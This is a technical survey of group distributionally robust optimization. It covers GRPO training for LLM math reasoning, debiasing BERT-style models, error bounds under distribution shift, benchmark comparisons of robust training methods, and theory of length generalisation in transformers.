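Developers often train models to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is unrelated to Group Robust Preference Optimization despite sharing its acronym. In GRPO, a "group" is a set of attempts at one prompt. If the model makes four attempts, each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of the four, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If one attempt is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

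In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Panaganti, Liang and colleagues form the groups for DRO using the model's own success rate. They keep a running estimate of how often the model solves each prompt at least once in eight attempts, and sort the prompts by this estimate into bins of 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. A prompt changes bins only when its estimate crosses the boundary by a set margin, so that chance fluctuations don't move it back and forth.

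These groups need no labels, but they change what worst-group performance means. The hardest bin contains the prompts with a success rate below 10%, so as the model improves, prompts leave the bin but the bin's success rate stays below 10%. Because the groups change during training, the usual guarantee for every mixture of fixed groups doesn't carry over to the whole run.

Panaganti and colleagues' *prompt reweighting* gives bins with higher loss more influence on training. It keeps a moving average $S_b$ of each bin $b$'s mean loss and multiplies the advantages of the bin's prompts by $e^{\eta S_b}$, up to a cap. Because $S_b$ is an average of recent losses, the ratio of two bins' weights stays constant when the difference in their losses is constant. With the standard multiplicative update, the ratio would keep growing.

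However, the loss in $S_b$ is GRPO's training loss, not the error rate. When every attempt at a prompt fails, the reward-dependent part of this loss is zero, so the hardest prompts need not have the highest loss. This may help explain why the weight moved towards the bins with success rates of 60–90% rather than the bin with the most failures. Panaganti and colleagues call these bins the reasoning frontier and see the shift as a benefit, because the model can learn most from problems it sometimes solves.

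Their other mechanism, *attempt allocation*, leaves the weights alone and changes the number of attempts per prompt, while keeping the average at four. Suppose bin $b$ contains a share $q_b$ of the prompts, and the noise in the learning signal from a single attempt has variance $v_b$. With $n_b$ attempts the variance is about $v_b/n_b$, and the allocation that minimises the average variance is

$$n_b=\bar n\,\frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_j q_j\sqrt{v_j}},$$

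where $\bar n$ is the average number of attempts. If half the prompts have a variance of 1 and half a variance of 9, the best allocation is two attempts for the first half and six for the second. This lowers the average variance from 1.25 to 1.

In practice, the algorithm isn't given the variances, so it learns by trial which number of attempts works best for each bin. It also applies a penalty per attempt, which rises whenever the total number of attempts exceeds the budget. Although Panaganti and colleagues call the algorithm an adversary, it helps the learner by making its updates less noisy. By their estimate, it reduced the standard error of the training signal by 23–37% compared with using four attempts for every prompt.

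They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 base model on 14,100 mathematical problems, testing each mechanism separately against ordinary GRPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt reweighting | Attempt allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

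The paper's main gains of 9–13% are relative, equal to 5–7 percentage points. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run. Average single-attempt accuracy also rose on all six sets of test problems, for every model and both mechanisms. The gains weren't concentrated on the hardest problems. On AIME, the competition on which all three models scored lowest, accuracy rose by only 1.3–2.7 points, whereas the smallest model gained about 13 points on the much easier MATH 500.

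The only worst-group accuracies come from a small additional experiment on the MATH dataset, which tested prompt reweighting but not attempt allocation. Worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a more standard form of group DRO and 39.6% with prompt reweighting. The standard form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while prompt reweighting spread it over about 24. These results support smoothing the weights, but the evidence for attempt allocation covers only average performance.

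Both mechanisms use the same number of attempts as GRPO, but training is slower overall. Panaganti and colleagues attribute this partly to the time spent computing the advantages. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this took 0.36 seconds per step with prompt reweighting and 0.45 with attempt allocation, compared with 0.04 for GRPO.

### Fine-tuning against stereotypes

In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) apply group DRO to social bias in BERT and three related models. They fine-tune each model to fill in missing words in sentences about demographic groups, such as "dads" in a question about middle-aged dads. For standard group DRO, they group the sentences by demographic category (gender, race or religion).

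A low loss on every one of these groups doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Sentences about men and women both belong to the gender group, so a model could do equally well on gender, race and religion while still associating doctors with men. Gandhi and colleagues test separately whether the training reduces stereotypes, using existing benchmarks.

RobustDebias forms its groups automatically. A small network compresses the model's representation of each sentence and sorts the sentences into six clusters, giving more weight to demographics that are rare in the data. Fine-tuning then uses only the highest losses in each cluster. An earlier method, TopK-AE, does the same without any information about demographics.

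One of the benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs, contains pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability, so 50 is ideal. The following table shows how far the score was from 50 for the worst of the three demographics, calculated from Gandhi and colleagues' results:

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
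|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.0 | 15.8 | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| Group DRO | 12.9 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| TopK-AE | 4.2 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| RobustDebias | 6.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

By this measure, standard group DRO helped the worst demographic on all four models, and RobustDebias helped more. On StereoSet, a similar benchmark that combines several demographics in one score, the average distance from 50 was 11.4 points for ERM, 9.4 for group DRO, 4.9 for TopK-AE and 4.2 for RobustDebias. Most of RobustDebias's improvement over group DRO therefore came from the parts it shares with TopK-AE, and demographic information accounted for less than a point of it.

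The advantage was less reliable when the three demographics were a minority of the training data. Gandhi and colleagues added sentences about body type, age and ability until gender, race and religion made up only 23% of the data. BERT's worst CrowS-Pairs score was then 12.9 points from 50 with RobustDebias, 12.3 with standard group DRO and 18.2 with ERM. The paper's main text describes one training run per method, but its appendix describes averages over five runs, so it's unclear how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

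## What happens when the test data shift

Group DRO's guarantee assumes that each group has the same distribution at test time as in training. Suppose five hospitals train a shared model. One of them may later treat twice as many patients, which changes only the proportions of known groups. Another may buy a new scanner, which changes the data inside its group. A sixth hospital may start using the model, adding a group that never appeared in training.

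The worst-group error is still an upper bound on the test error if only the group proportions change. If the data distribution within a group changes or a new group appears, the bound needs an extra term, which can be large.

### How quickly the guarantee weakens

Let $P_g$ be the distribution of group $g$, $Q$ the test distribution, and $M_q=\sum_g q_gP_g$ a mixture of the groups. The *total variation distance* between $Q$ and $M_q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event:

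$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,M_q)=\max_A\,\lvert Q(A)-M_q(A)\rvert.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Now let $A$ be the event that model $h$ makes a mistake. The probability of this event is the model's error rate, so the error on $Q$ exceeds the error on $M_q$ by at most the distance between them. The error on $M_q$ is at most the worst-group error. This is true of every mixture, and the nearest one gives the tightest bound:

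$$R_Q(h)\ \le\ \max_g R_g(h)+\min_q \mathrm{TV}(Q,M_q).$$

If the worst-group error is 10%, the bound on the test error is 15% at a distance of 0.05 and 40% at a distance of 0.3. At 0.9 the bound reaches 100% and rules nothing out. The same bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, but not for cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

An error of 40% can occur. Suppose the nearest mixture consists of 100 equally likely patient records, and the model gets 10 of them wrong. If 30 new records that the model gets wrong replace 30 that it got right, the distance is 0.3 and the error is 40%. If the model got all 30 new records right, the distance would still be 0.3, but the error would stay at 10%.

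When the data change inside group $g$, the error on that group is at most $R_g(h)+\mathrm{TV}(Q_g,P_g)$ by the same argument, where $Q_g$ is the group's new distribution. Model B in the opening example has errors of 5% and 8%. If the smaller group's distribution shifts by a total variation distance of 0.3, the error on that group could reach 38%. The average error on the original 95–5 mix would then rise only from 5.15% to 6.65%, so someone who monitors only the average could easily miss the change.

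With a new group, even a harmless difference can make the distance large. Suppose a program that sorts scans by colour flags 95% of those from the sixth hospital but only 5% of those from each of the other hospitals. The new group is then at least 0.9 away from every mixture, which makes the bound useless even if the colours have no effect on the model's predictions. We therefore mostly need experiments to find out how well a model does on a new group.

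### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and trained over 10,000 models. They describe each input by its *core features* $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label $y$, and an *attribute* $a$, such as the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

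$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

They assume that the first factor stays the same at test time, so a shift can act only through the attribute or the label. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds appear on land. If the background depends only on the kind of bird, a land background divides the odds that a bird is a waterbird by about 19. In the test set, half of each kind of bird is on land, so the background should not change the odds.

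Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic types of shift, which can occur together:

- *Spurious correlation*: the attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test data.
- *Attribute imbalance*: some values of the attribute are much rarer in training than others, but not in the test data.
- *Class imbalance*: some labels are much rarer in training than others, but not in the test data.
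- *Attribute generalisation*: the test data contain values of the attribute that never occur in training.

Only attribute generalisation involves new groups. The other types change the proportions of groups already in the training data, so the worst-group guarantee covers them if the user knows the groups.

In the main comparison, the algorithms received no group labels at all, and group DRO had to use the classes as its groups. Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, presented at a conference in 2025, report results on eight of the same datasets with group DRO trained on predefined groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent from both papers. The last three datasets have test groups that are missing from training:

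| Dataset | ERM, no group labels | Group DRO on classes | ERM, groups available | Group DRO on predefined groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 62.6 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 85.6 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 70.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | 66.8 | 76.0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7 | 74.7 | 50.2 | 74.5 |
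| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1 | 59.2 | – | – |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6 | 67.4 | – | – |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 80.4 | 83.7 | – | – |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | 76.8 | 76.4 | – | – |
| NICO++ (objects in new contexts) | 35.0 | 31.1 | 37.6 | 37.8 |
| Living17 (new kinds of animal) | 27.7 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

Without group labels, group DRO averages 64.5% over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM. CheXpert accounts for 60% of that gain, and excluding it reduces the average gain from 4.6 points to 2.0.

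Yang and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms improve worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but hardly at all under attribute imbalance. They also conclude that the algorithms do worse than ERM under attribute generalisation. The results with predefined groups suggest that the algorithms fail on attribute imbalance partly because they lack group labels. On MultiNLI, for which Yang and colleagues list attribute imbalance as the only shift, group DRO scores 2.3 points below ERM when it uses classes as groups, but 9.2 points above ERM when it has the predefined groups.

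Group DRO helps when known groups appear in new proportions, but gives no reliable benefit on groups outside the training data, as the theory would lead one to expect. On the six datasets in the last two columns whose test groups all occur in training, it gains between 3.0 and 26.4 points. On NICO++ and Living17, which have new groups in the test data, the differences are +0.2 and −1.0, smaller than the variation between runs. Living17 has no attribute labels, so its classes are the only groups available.

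Yang and colleagues also tested which part of the network needs to change by rebalancing the data for either the layers that produce the features or the final classifier. Rebalancing for the classifier improved on ERM by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, which fits the earlier results on retraining the last layer. It made no difference under attribute imbalance, where rebalancing for the feature layers gained 1.1 points. Neither helped with new groups. ERM's features therefore seem good enough for only some shifts, although the 1.1-point gain is weak evidence that better balancing would fix the rest.

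### Choosing a model and judging it

Someone without group labels still has to decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules with an ideal one that picks the point of highest worst-group accuracy. Across six datasets, stopping at the highest validation accuracy on the worst class gave a worst-group accuracy that averaged 1.8 points below the ideal. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy left it 15.0 points below on average, and 30.9 points below on CheXpert.

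Worst-class accuracy works well when a neglected group makes up a large part of its class. It works less well on CelebA, where it lost 5.0 points. Only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in that validation set are men, so a model that misclassified all of these men would lose only six points of accuracy on the blond class. Validation group labels remain useful in such cases, but worst-class accuracy needs no group labels and is far better than overall accuracy.

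High worst-group accuracy can also come with poor results on other measures. In the datasets that Yang and colleagues examined most closely, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case *precision*, which is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, taken for the worst class. To see how this happens, suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease:

| Model | Sick patients found | False alarms | Accuracy on the sick | Accuracy on the healthy | Precision for disease |
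|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 60 | 40 | 60% | 95.6% | 60% |
| F | 90 | 210 | 90% | 76.7% | 30% |

When the groups are the sick and the healthy, worst-group accuracy is 60% for E and 76.7% for F, but 70% of F's alarms are false. F may be better for screening if a follow-up test is cheap, but much worse if each alarm leads to surgery. The choice between them therefore depends partly on what happens after an alarm, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure.

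The pretraining data also matter. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains in worst-group accuracy on images when they replaced ImageNet-1K, the usual pretraining set, with the larger ImageNet-21K, and again with SWAG, which is larger still. Pretraining with labels usually did better than pretraining without them. Choosing a vision transformer over a standard image network had no consistent effect.

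### Domains that training never covered

A *domain* is a source of data, such as a hospital, a country or a style of image, and *domain generalisation* means doing well on a domain that is absent from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released the DomainBed benchmark for this problem in 2020, and Koh and colleagues released WILDS, which uses shifts from real applications, in 2021. Yang and colleagues later followed DomainBed's approach to tuning by giving every algorithm the same number of random settings to try, 16 in their case.

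Jeong and colleagues collect scores on three WILDS tasks. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue, with a test hospital that is absent from training. iWildCam contains photographs of animals from automatic cameras, with new cameras at test time. PovertyMap asks for an estimate of wealth from satellite images of new countries. Higher scores are better in all rows:

| Task and measure | ERM | Group DRO | Multi-expert DRO |
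|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 70.8 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy with ImageNet pretraining (%) | 84.2 | – | – |
| iWildCam, F1 averaged over species (%) | 31.0 | 23.9 | 31.5 |
| PovertyMap, average correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| PovertyMap, worst-group correlation | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Group DRO does worse than ERM in every row where both have a score. The differences on Camelyon17 and PovertyMap are within the variation between runs, but the seven-point loss on iWildCam is larger than that variation. The scores for ERM and group DRO come from earlier work, so they are best read as results for the original methods. Pretraining raised ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 by 13.4 points, putting it well above the listed result for group DRO.

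There is no strong reason to expect group DRO to outperform other methods on a new domain, such as a hospital absent from the training data. Giving more weight to the training hospital where the model does worst helps at a new hospital only if both are difficult for similar reasons. If the worst training hospital is difficult merely because its data are noisy, the extra weight may make the model rely less on features that would carry over.

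### A separate classifier for each group

Jeong and colleagues suggest another weakness of group DRO, which is that one classifier has to serve groups whose best decision rules differ. Their *multi-expert DRO* (MEDRO) shares the feature layers but gives each of the $k$ groups its own final classifier, called an expert. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the risk of group $i$'s expert on group $j$'s data. The method minimises

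$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_{i,i}+\gamma\max_{i,j}R_{i,j},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The sum trains each expert for its own group, and the maximum penalises the worst mismatch between an expert and a group. With four groups there are 16 such risks to follow, and with 50 groups there are 2,500.

The model can average the scores from all the experts, so it doesn't need an example's group label at test time. The mismatched pairs also matter because this average includes experts from other groups. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the averaged model's loss on group $j$ is at most the average of $R_{1,j},\dots,R_{k,j}$. The largest of the $k^2$ risks is therefore an upper bound on the averaged model's loss on every group.

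On the eight datasets in the earlier table, MEDRO's worst-group accuracy averages 69.5%, compared with 67.4% for group DRO. To check whether the additional classifiers alone explain this difference, Jeong and colleagues gave group DRO the same number of classifiers, which raised its average to only 67.8%. Adding a small *gating network*, which sets how much weight each expert gets for a given input, raised MEDRO's average to 70.0%, but they trained this network on validation data with group labels.

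These gains are real but small compared with the differences between simpler methods. Weighting each group by the inverse of its size averages 68.7% on the same datasets, and LISA, which trains on blended pairs of examples, averages 69.3%. MEDRO scores 3.6 points higher than pretrained ERM on Camelyon17 and about the same on iWildCam.

Each of the $k^2$ risks is an average over one of the $k$ original distributions, although Jeong and colleagues describe them as a larger uncertainty set. The method covers more ways the model can be wrong on known data, but it doesn't cover new data. The worst-case guarantee therefore doesn't explain the method's results on new domains, which are an experimental finding.

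### Allowing for change inside a group

Small groups are the most likely to differ at test time, because a few training examples may not represent the group well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) enlarges the uncertainty set, also called the ambiguity set, to cover such differences. The adversary chooses the group proportions, as in group DRO, and can also alter each group's distribution within a limit.

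They measure the change by a *Wasserstein distance*, which depends on how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another. Their version uses the largest distance that any single example has to move. Total variation would be less suitable, because two sets of photographs with no image in common are at the maximum distance even if they look almost the same. Distances based on reweighting would also be less suitable, because an adversary that can only reweight the training examples cannot produce a photograph of a man with glasses from photographs of men without them.

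Jo and colleagues measure movement in the features $z(x)$ that enter the network's last layer, not in the pixels, and keep the label fixed. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\Big[\max_{\lVert z'-z(x)\rVert\le\varepsilon_g}\ell(z',y)\Big],\qquad \varepsilon_g=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

The limit $\varepsilon_g$ is larger for small groups. In Waterbirds, it is 7.9 times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct answer a score of 2, so the cross-entropy is 0.127. If moving the features as far as the limit allows lowers the score to 1.4, the example counts as having a loss of 0.220.

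The additional loss here depends on the model, so training can reduce it by making predictions less sensitive to small changes in the features. Sagawa and colleagues' group adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ is a constant that training cannot change.

In each training step, the algorithm moves the example's features once in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back if they exceed the limit. It then uses the altered features to update the group weight and the model as usual. The extra gradient passes only through the last layer, so it should take little computation. Tuning $\varepsilon$ adds more work. To imitate a shift without using any shifted test data, Jo and colleagues order each group's examples by their features, hold out the first fifth and then the last fifth, and choose the $\varepsilon$ that gives the best accuracy on the smallest group.

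They tested the method by changing only the smallest group in three datasets. In Waterbirds, the training waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, and the test ones were all seabirds, such as gulls. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore them in the test set. CMNIST contains coloured handwritten digits, and they rotated the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

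| Dataset | Group DRO, original data | Hierarchical method, original data | Group DRO, shifted data | Hierarchical method, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |

On CelebA, group DRO loses almost 30 points when the blond men in the test data wear glasses. The distance between the original and new groups of blond men is 1, since no photograph can belong to both, so the bound allowed any result. The hierarchical method recovers 12 of those points but loses 1.1 points in average accuracy, and it falls far short of its own result on the original data.

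Wrong labels make Waterbirds seem to get easier after the shift, because the original data label three landbird species as waterbirds. With corrected labels, group DRO scores 94.1% before the shift and 91.7% after it, compared with 95.1% and 93.7% for the hierarchical method. A shift within a group can therefore do very little harm or a great deal, depending on whether it affects the features the model uses.

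The CelebA result deserves some caution, because few blond men in the dataset wear glasses. The reported variation is across repeated training runs and doesn't include the effect of which photographs were chosen. Jo and colleagues also designed the shifts, and every shift affects a single group.

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use a similar idea but alter the inputs themselves. Their Wasserstein distance is the average distance that examples have to move. Instead of enforcing a strict limit, they charge the adversary for movement, so for each training example $(x,y)$ it looks for the altered example $z$ that maximises

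$$\ell(z)-\gamma\,c\big((x,y),z\big),$$

where $c$ is the distance moved and $\gamma$ its price. The search takes 100 gradient steps for every training example in every iteration. Over the 200 iterations of their experiment, that makes 20,000 additional gradients per example. This is affordable for the small network they used, but would be very expensive for a large one.

They predicted income from US census data, with six groups defined by race and income. All education levels were equally common in the training data, while the test data had the natural proportions. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 56% for group DRO and 61% for their method. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 26 points with group DRO and 19 with their method.

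The variation between runs was 4 points for group DRO and 6 for the new method, so the results overlap. In a second test, the shares of people with more and less education ranged from 90–10 to 10–90. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 40–45%, against 60–63% for the new method. This difference is much larger, but the paper reports each method at its best value of $\gamma$, a setting that group DRO doesn't have.

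The best penalty on movement in the main experiment was also tiny, at 0.0001, so the number and size of the steps probably limited the adversary more than the penalty did. If so, the method's robustness depends on details of the search that are not part of the formal uncertainty set.

For this shift, the user could more simply split each of the six groups into people with more and less education, because every level of education occurs in the training data. Much of the change inside the groups would then become a change in the proportions of 12 smaller groups, which ordinary group DRO already covers. The user would have to know that education will shift, and each group would have fewer examples. Splitting the groups wouldn't have helped with the glasses, because the training set contained no blond men who wore them.

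### When the adversary has too much freedom

A larger uncertainty set covers more shifts, but it can also make the objective useless. With the 0–1 loss, if an adversary can reweight individual examples, the objective ranks models by their average error, as in the comparison of models A and B. Hu and colleagues call this outcome too pessimistic because the method produces a classifier suited to the training distribution, which is already the goal of ERM.

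Smoother losses don't remove the problem. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, robust training with common losses such as cross-entropy has a solution that makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest average error. They also show that, even with limited data and restricted models, including neural networks with a single output, ERM could settle on the same solution as robust training if it used a *steeper* loss, one that grows faster on badly misclassified examples. Robust training of this kind therefore amounts to switching to a loss function that is more sensitive to outliers.

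The proofs no longer apply when the adversary has only one weight per group. For one common distance measure, and a set whose size $\delta$ is not too large, the worst-case risk is then

$$R+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the average risk and $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the training data. The second term measures how unequal the group risks are. With $\delta=0.5$, the adversary can raise group 2 in the opening example from 5% of the data to about 20%, and the worst-case error is 9.8% for model A and 5.6% for model B.

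If the adversary can weight single examples, the same formula applies with two "groups", the examples the model gets right and those it gets wrong. The worst-case error becomes $R+\sqrt{\delta R(1-R)}$, which is 17.6% for A and 20.8% for B. The set is the same size in both calculations, but B, the model that serves both named groups, has the lower worst-case error only when the adversary must weight whole groups.

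Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using the class labels as groups and measuring the error under the worst reweighting of the classes. The grouped method had a clearly lower error than ERM on seven datasets and about the same on the eighth. The ungrouped method did worse than ERM on five. On a letter-recognition task, this worst-case error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for the ungrouped method and 22.5% for the grouped one. The grouped method's average error was higher, at 19.3% against 14.3% for ERM.

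These theorems don't apply directly to methods that move examples instead of reweighting them, but keeping the groups still worked better in experiments. In the census task, an ungrouped Wasserstein method reached a worst-group accuracy of 3%, below ERM's 8%. Jo and colleagues also tested an ungrouped Wasserstein method on their shifted versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, and its worst-group accuracy was well below the hierarchical method's at every limit they tried. Without groups, the adversary cannot make a rare group more common as a whole, which is the change that group DRO handles best.

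## Sequence lengths as groups

A model trained to add 15-digit numbers may later have to add 20-digit ones. *Length generalisation* means staying accurate on sequences longer than any in the training data. If each length counts as a group, these longer sequences form new groups. The training data contains no sequences of these lengths, so its total variation distance from each new group is 1, and the total variation bound gives no useful guarantee. But different lengths often have more in common than different hospitals do. The same rule for adding two numbers works at every length, so a model that learns the rule from short sequences could apply it to long ones.

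Models don't always learn the rule. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit addition and then failed on 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones.

### A good total with one bad length

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, ask when success on short sequences guarantees success on long ones. Let $R_t(h)$ be the risk of model $h$ on sequences of length $t$, and let $T$ be the longest length in training. Ordinary training minimises the total,

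$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t(h).$$

Suppose there are 100 lengths and the target is an error of at most 0.01 at each. A model with an error of exactly 0.01 at every length meets all 100 targets, and its total error is 1.0. A model with an error of 0.9 at one length and none at the other 99 misses a target, but it scores better under ordinary training because its total error is only 0.9.

If the total is exactly zero, no length can have a positive error. Ahuja and Mansouri use this to show that ordinary training is enough for a finite class that contains the correct rule. Once $T$ is large enough, every model with a total of zero is also perfect at all longer lengths.

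Training on a single length gives a weaker check. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) describes a model that is exact only at the one length it was trained on. With a training length of 10, its output at length $t$ is off by $a(10-t)/9$ for some constant $a$. The error is $-a$ at length 19 but zero at length 10, so sequences of length 10 can't reveal the errors at other lengths.

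For infinite classes, such as networks with real-valued parameters, Ahuja and Mansouri allow an error of up to $\varepsilon$ and impose that limit at each length separately. Their *constrained learner* starts with a finite set of candidate parameter settings, $\Theta_c$, and keeps

$$S_T=\{\theta\in\Theta_c:\ R_t(\theta)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } t=1,\dots,T\}.$$

Ahuja and Mansouri compare this to collaborative learning, with each length as a player. Blum and colleagues' algorithm draws samples and may combine several classifiers, whereas the constrained learner assumes the risks are known and looks for single models that satisfy the constraints. Ahuja and Mansouri also note the similarity to group DRO, which would look for the candidate with the smallest $\max_t R_t(\theta)$.

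### Why the surviving models work at every length

Ahuja and Mansouri prove that there is a finite length $T_0$ such that, for any $T$ above $T_0$, every model in $S_T$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at all lengths, including those longer than $T$. They assume that some parameter setting $\theta^*$ gives the correct answer every time. They also assume that a small change in the parameters has a limited effect on the output, however long the sequence:

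$$\lVert h(x;\theta)-h(x;\theta')\rVert\ \le\ M\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert\quad\text{for every sequence } x \text{ of every length}.$$

$M$ is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the output can change. The proof has four steps:

1. **Cover the parameters.** If the set of allowed parameters is bounded, a finite set of candidates can be dense enough that every allowed setting lies within $\varepsilon/M$ of one of them. This set is a *cover*. The candidate nearest to $\theta^*$ gives outputs within $\varepsilon$ of the correct ones at every length. Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$, which is below $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon<1$, so this candidate always survives.
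2. **Raise the training length.** Each new length adds a condition and removes none. $S_{T+1}$ is therefore either the same as $S_T$ or smaller.
3. **Wait for the last removal.** A finite set can lose members only finitely many times. After some length $T_0$, it never changes again.
4. **Rule out late failures.** Suppose a model that survives beyond $T_0$ had an error above $\varepsilon$ at some greater length. The learner would remove it on reaching that length, but the set no longer changes. No such model can exist.

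For example, take five candidates. Three of them first exceed the error limit at lengths 3, 8 and 40, and the other two never do:

| Longest training length | Surviving candidates | Survivors that fail at some longer length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 39 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 |

The set doesn't change between lengths 8 and 39, but one of its three survivors fails at length 40. Someone who stopped at length 30 because nothing had changed for 22 lengths might choose that one. The theorem guarantees that $T_0$ exists but gives no way to recognise it.

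### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption, realisability, is that the correct rule lies in the class, so at least one candidate always remains in the set. Without it, every candidate might fail at some length. Ahuja and Mansouri found in their experiments that models did not generalise to longer sequences when the correct rule lay outside the class. They believe the theorem can be adapted to this case.

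The proof also uses the exact risk at each length, which would take unlimited data to measure. With a finite sample, a model with a true error of 1.1% can pass a test for 1% error by luck, and the more candidates there are, the more of them will pass this way.

The requirement that $M$ not depend on length excludes some simple models. One example is a model that multiplies its parameter by the sum of its inputs, each between 0 and 1. Changing the parameter by 0.01 can change the output by as much as 10 on a sequence of 1,000 inputs, and by more on longer ones. A model that uses the average instead meets the requirement, because the same change alters the output by at most 0.01 at any length.

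Recurrent models, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory, meet the requirement if the memory fades. If each step multiplies the old memory by 0.9, an item keeps less than 0.003% of its original influence after 100 steps. A model that keeps a running total doesn't qualify, because it carries its memory forward in full.

The class must be restricted in some way. An unrestricted class contains a model that follows the correct rule up to length $T$ and adds a constant to every answer after that, and it can't be told apart from the correct model on sequences of length $T$ or less. Ahuja and Mansouri prove that with very tight restrictions, ordinary training is enough and the training length can be as short as two or three. This holds, for example, for a model that adds up features of the separate inputs and passes the sum through a single simple layer, provided that the training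 inputs are varied enough.

Between these extremes, the theorem gives no formula for $T_0$. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, explain why the data can make a formula impossible. Suppose short sequences use one set of symbols and long ones use another. The switch could come at any length, so no finite training length is always enough. A bound on $T_0$ therefore needs an assumption about how long sequences resemble short ones.

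### How long the training sequences have to be

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 look for such bounds for *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes each token using *attention*, which takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it.

Izzo and colleagues find a short sequence that has the same effect on the model as a long one. For instance, the output of a simple one-layer transformer may depend only on the proportion of each token. A million-token sequence that is 30% *a*'s then has the same effect as a ten-token sequence with three *a*'s. If the trained model and the correct one agree on all short sequences, they must also nearly agree on the long ones.

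For one-layer transformers with limited numerical precision, the training length that suffices is of order

$$\max\left\{2^{p/\gamma},\ \frac{W^2P^7v^6\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one. $W$ measures the size of the model's parameters, $v$ is the number of different tokens, $P$ is the period with which position information repeats, and $\tau$ is the distance over which relative position matters.

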